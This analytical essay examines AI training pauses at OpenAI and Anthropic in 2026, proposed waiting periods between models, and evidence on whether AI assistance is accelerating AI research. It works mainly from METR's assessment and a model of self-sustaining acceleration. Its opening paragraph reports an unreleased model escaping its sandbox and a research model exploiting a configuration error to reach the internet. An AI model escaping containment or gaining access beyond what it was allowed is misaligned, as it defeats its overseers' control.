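OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*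 (2026), after what The Tribune reported was an 11-day pause.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is still in force. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend it if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the decision.

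Pauses of this length would hardly show on a chart. At 14 ECI points a year, 11 days of lost progress amounts to 0.4 points and six weeks to 1.6, while the 90% range for a new record-holder spans about nine points. The actual losses could be smaller, because researchers can continue other work in the meantime. A delay to a training run would also affect public scores only months later, when the model would have come out.

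Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders can't confirm Anthropic's delay because nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. It notes that Anthropic released new models in September and November. But the essay accepts that something in the schedule probably moved. It also points out that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement there would have carried legal risk.

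A waiting period repeated for every model could matter more than a single pause. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to make future models more capable, with exceptions for safety and security work. Amodei wants legislation to require 60 to 90 days. Suppose a developer takes four months to build each model and can't start the next until the wait is over. A 14-day wait would cut the number of generations per year by about 10%, and a 90-day wait by 43%. These are upper limits, because the developer can keep using its previous model during the wait.

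If models arrived faster, the 14 days would take up a larger share of the time between one model and the next. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. At intervals of about six weeks, the newest model would be barred from capabilities research for a third of that time.

In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly. Whether such restraint can slow the overall trend depends on competitors. If one company stops, another takes the record, and Amodei himself says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

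In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement. No such agreement exists, but one on that scale would slow the trend far more than any pause so far.

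### AI that speeds up AI research

Automating AI research could outweigh some of these constraints. AI systems already write code, run experiments and suggest ideas at the companies that develop them, so a better model can shorten the time to the next one.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR examined data on training compute, staff and unreleased models. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the rough doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. It tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, which implies that without this help the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its earlier level.

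Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate depends heavily on the analysis. Different ways of handling the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, which is the more relevant figure for the industry-wide trend. METR also warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

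Reports from staff are weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, because respondents put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. Anthropic's published index of its own research automation is also self-reported.

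Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions, but the result was not what some informed people expected. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

A faster pace isn't the same as a pace that keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up even if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stop growing. In their model, this happens if the following product is greater than 1:

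(return to research) × (research gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency)

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort both seem to have grown about threefold a year, so the ratio is about 1. For the last term, they use the slope of the ECI against the logarithm of compute, which is about 6.5. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by more than about 15%, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15.

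They then compare this threshold with reported productivity gains. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released when studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI. Anthropic's researchers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value may be lower, at about 4% per point if the gain was twofold.

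This result is compatible with METR's. In the model, 9% per point gives a product of about 0.56, so a 1% improvement from outside leads to another 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. A loop of that strength can more than double the effect of growing compute and staff, but it can't keep going without that growth. Anthropic's compute grew throughout the period METR studied, so the observed speed-up doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating if compute stopped growing.

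The threshold is sensitive to its inputs. The table recalculates it for other growth rates, including an Epoch AI estimate, cited in the paper, that efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of training are included.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 13% |
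| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 15% |

If efficiency gains were tenfold a year and research effort grew only threefold, the reported 9% would already be above the threshold. But that combination fits the ECI badly. If training compute also grew fourfold a year, then with a slope of 6.5 the ECI would rise about 24 points a year, compared with the observed 14. With threefold efficiency gains, it would rise about 16. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

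The 9% is also an average over more than a year, while the condition depends on how much the *next* ECI point will add. Cunningham and colleagues expect that amount to rise as models improve. In their summary of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

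### Why an acceleration might not last

AI assistance helps with some parts of research more than others, and the parts it helps least can limit overall progress. Suppose half the compute in a training process goes to a step that AI can improve and half to a step that it can't. Making the first step ten times more efficient reduces the total compute from 100 units to 55, and even eliminating that step's compute entirely would reduce the total only to 50. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up, then stalls until AI also learns to improve the other step.

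Better algorithms may also need more compute to be useful. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with this formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. With both at 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because capability depends on the smaller number, which is still 10. Raising T to 20 as well brings capability to 400. If progress works this way, automated researchers could invent excellent algorithms but need more chips before capability improved.

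METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the review. Anthropic redacted the analysis, and Whitfill and colleagues' evidence on compute comes from before this speed-up, so how far research can outpace compute remains unclear.

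### What forecasters assume

Forecasters of AI progress differ largely in where they expect new methods to come from. Toby Ord, who expects progress to slow from 2027, counts only existing methods. If a new method arrived with a starting cost as low as RL's in 2024, the slowdown could come later.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that improvements will keep coming in proportion to experimental compute, as they did up to 2025, but not that any particular method will arrive. Progress would be faster than they forecast if AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, and slower if new ideas ran out while compute was still growing.

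People who expect a steeper trend generally think AI systems will find many of the improvements themselves. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* describes progress that speeds up as AI takes over AI research. Mowshowitz judges that the speed-up METR measured is several months ahead of that scenario. In May 2026, Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help. That ability wouldn't guarantee acceleration, because in Cunningham and colleagues' model even fully automated research can slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

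In an August 2025 pilot study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute combines compute with algorithmic efficiency. The median expert answered 20%, and the median superforecaster answered 8%. Both groups answered more than a year before METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace.
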